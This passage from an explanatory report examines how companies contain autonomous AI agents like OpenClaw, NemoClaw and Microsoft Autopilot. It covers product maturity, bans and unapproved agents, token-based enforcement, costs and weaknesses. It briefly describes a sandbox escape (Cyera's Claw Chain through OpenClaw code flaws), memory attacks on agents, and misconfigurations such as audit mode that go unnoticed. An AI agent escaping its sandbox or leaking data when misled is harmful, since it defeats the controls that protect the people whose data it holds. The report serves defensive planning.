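Microsoft also contributes an OpenClaw feature that compares an installation's settings with a company's security rules and produces a record for auditors. For instance, it could detect that someone had switched off a sandbox, but only if the company's rules required one.

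All of these products are new, and most were still unsuitable for unrestricted use when their developers last described them.

| Product | Latest description of its status | Date |
|---|---|---|
| NemoClaw | Early preview for evaluation and testing | Spring 2026 |
| OpenClaw Enterprise | Usable for internal pilots, with version 1.0 due by the end of the year | 29 September 2026 |
| Microsoft Scout | Experimental release for selected customers | June 2026 |
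| Microsoft Autopilot | Beginning to reach customers in Microsoft's early-access programme, Frontier | 17 November 2026 |

The date for Autopilot comes from Spataro's *Copilot at Microsoft Ignite* (2026). Microsoft announced it alongside many features that customers could not yet use. Office Watch's *Microsoft Ignite 2026* (2026) counted 215 features in the conference announcements, of which only 76 were generally available.

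### Bans and unapproved agents

Many organisations have kept these agents out. In March 2026, China restricted the use of OpenClaw in state bodies and banks, although Chinese companies such as Tencent and Moonshot AI have built products on it. A public body or bank holds other people's data, so one employee's agent could harm many people besides that employee.

Lin writes that most organisations' IT departments ban agents like OpenClaw by default. This is an impression from conversations with organisations, not a survey, and it comes from a project that offers the remedy. Still, it is notable that OpenClaw's own developers admit companies find the ordinary version hard to accept.

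A ban is cheap and protects a company from flaws that nobody has discovered yet. Its main weakness is that employees can install OpenClaw on an ordinary computer without the IT department's permission. An employee can put it on a home laptop, connect it to a work mailbox and talk to it on Telegram. The company then loses the benefit of the agent and has no record of what it does.

Staff who break a ban also have a reason to hide it, so surveys about unapproved tools will probably miss some of them. Software that searches company computers will miss agents on home machines. A count of known installations is therefore likely to be too low. Answers to a broad survey question about "AI tools" may not concern agents that can send email at all.

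Companies can enforce a ban on personal agents more effectively by controlling access to accounts than by controlling computers. Administrators of Microsoft and Google business accounts can require approval before an outside program receives a token for an employee's mailbox. An unapproved agent then cannot connect in the usual way, wherever it runs. An employee could still let an agent control a browser that is already logged in, so this measure works best when the company also restricts which devices can open its accounts.

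An approved agent gives staff less reason to look for their own. This is the strongest practical argument for a perimeter over a ban, but it holds only if the approved agent is useful enough that staff choose it.

### Costs and weak points

A perimeter takes money and staff. Companies pay for Autopilot according to use, on top of the $30 licence for Microsoft 365 Copilot (Quickenden, 2026, *Copilot Autopilot is coming…*). An agent that works all day could therefore cost much more than an assistant that waits for questions. OpenClaw Enterprise is free, but a company needs engineers to run it and people to maintain its policies.

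Stricter limits also make agents slower and less capable. CapScope's permissions more than doubled the average running time. Refusing unknown addresses is especially inconvenient for research or travel planning, because the agent cannot know in advance which websites it will need. An operator who grows tired of refusals may permit whole groups of sites, and each permitted site adds a route for data to leave.

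Misconfiguration is probably the most common weakness, because a perimeter has so many settings. NVIDIA's *NemoClaw Security Best Practices* warns that every change to a control shifts the risk. Some unsafe settings are hard to notice because the agent still works normally. For example, an agent completes its tasks just as well when its web rules are in audit mode as when they are enforced, and often better. A company can find such errors only by testing, for example by having the agent try to contact a forbidden address and checking that the attempt fails.

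Flaws in connected software can undermine even a strong sandbox. Cyera's Claw Chain attack escaped from OpenShell through errors in OpenClaw's code, not through a failure of NVIDIA's kernel controls. For sandboxes that run on Kubernetes, a system for managing containers, NVIDIA offers an extra safeguard that would leave an escaped program with few rights on the host computer. The safeguard is off by default, and NVIDIA has not verified that it works with its own graphics processors.

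Outside tests offer some evidence about these systems. Cyera examined OpenClaw's use of OpenShell, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues attacked NanoClaw's memory, and Trail of Bits audited OpenClaw, on which Autopilot depends. None of them measured how often a complete perimeter stops a misled agent from leaking data. Lin's account and Microsoft's two announcements describe controls but don't report any attacks on them. OpenClaw's maintainers had promised a reference design showing how OpenClaw Enterprise's protections work together, which outsiders would need to judge OpenClaw Enterprise.

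Individuals benefit least from enterprise perimeters, although they can use some of the same software. OpenShell runs on a single workstation and sets up its control program automatically, and NemoClaw installs with one command. But whoever installs either one must also write the network policy, answer the approval requests and read the logs. Individuals therefore decide whether to relax the rules while wanting their own task finished, whereas companies give these jobs to people who did not ask for the agent and have no deadline to meet.

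An owner can still copy the simplest layers. Running the agent on an old computer with no personal files limits what it can read if it is misled. The owner can also give the agent a separate email account that receives only the messages it needs, such as newsletters or school notices. The agent then has no access to the invoices in the main mailbox, and the owner can close its account without losing their own.
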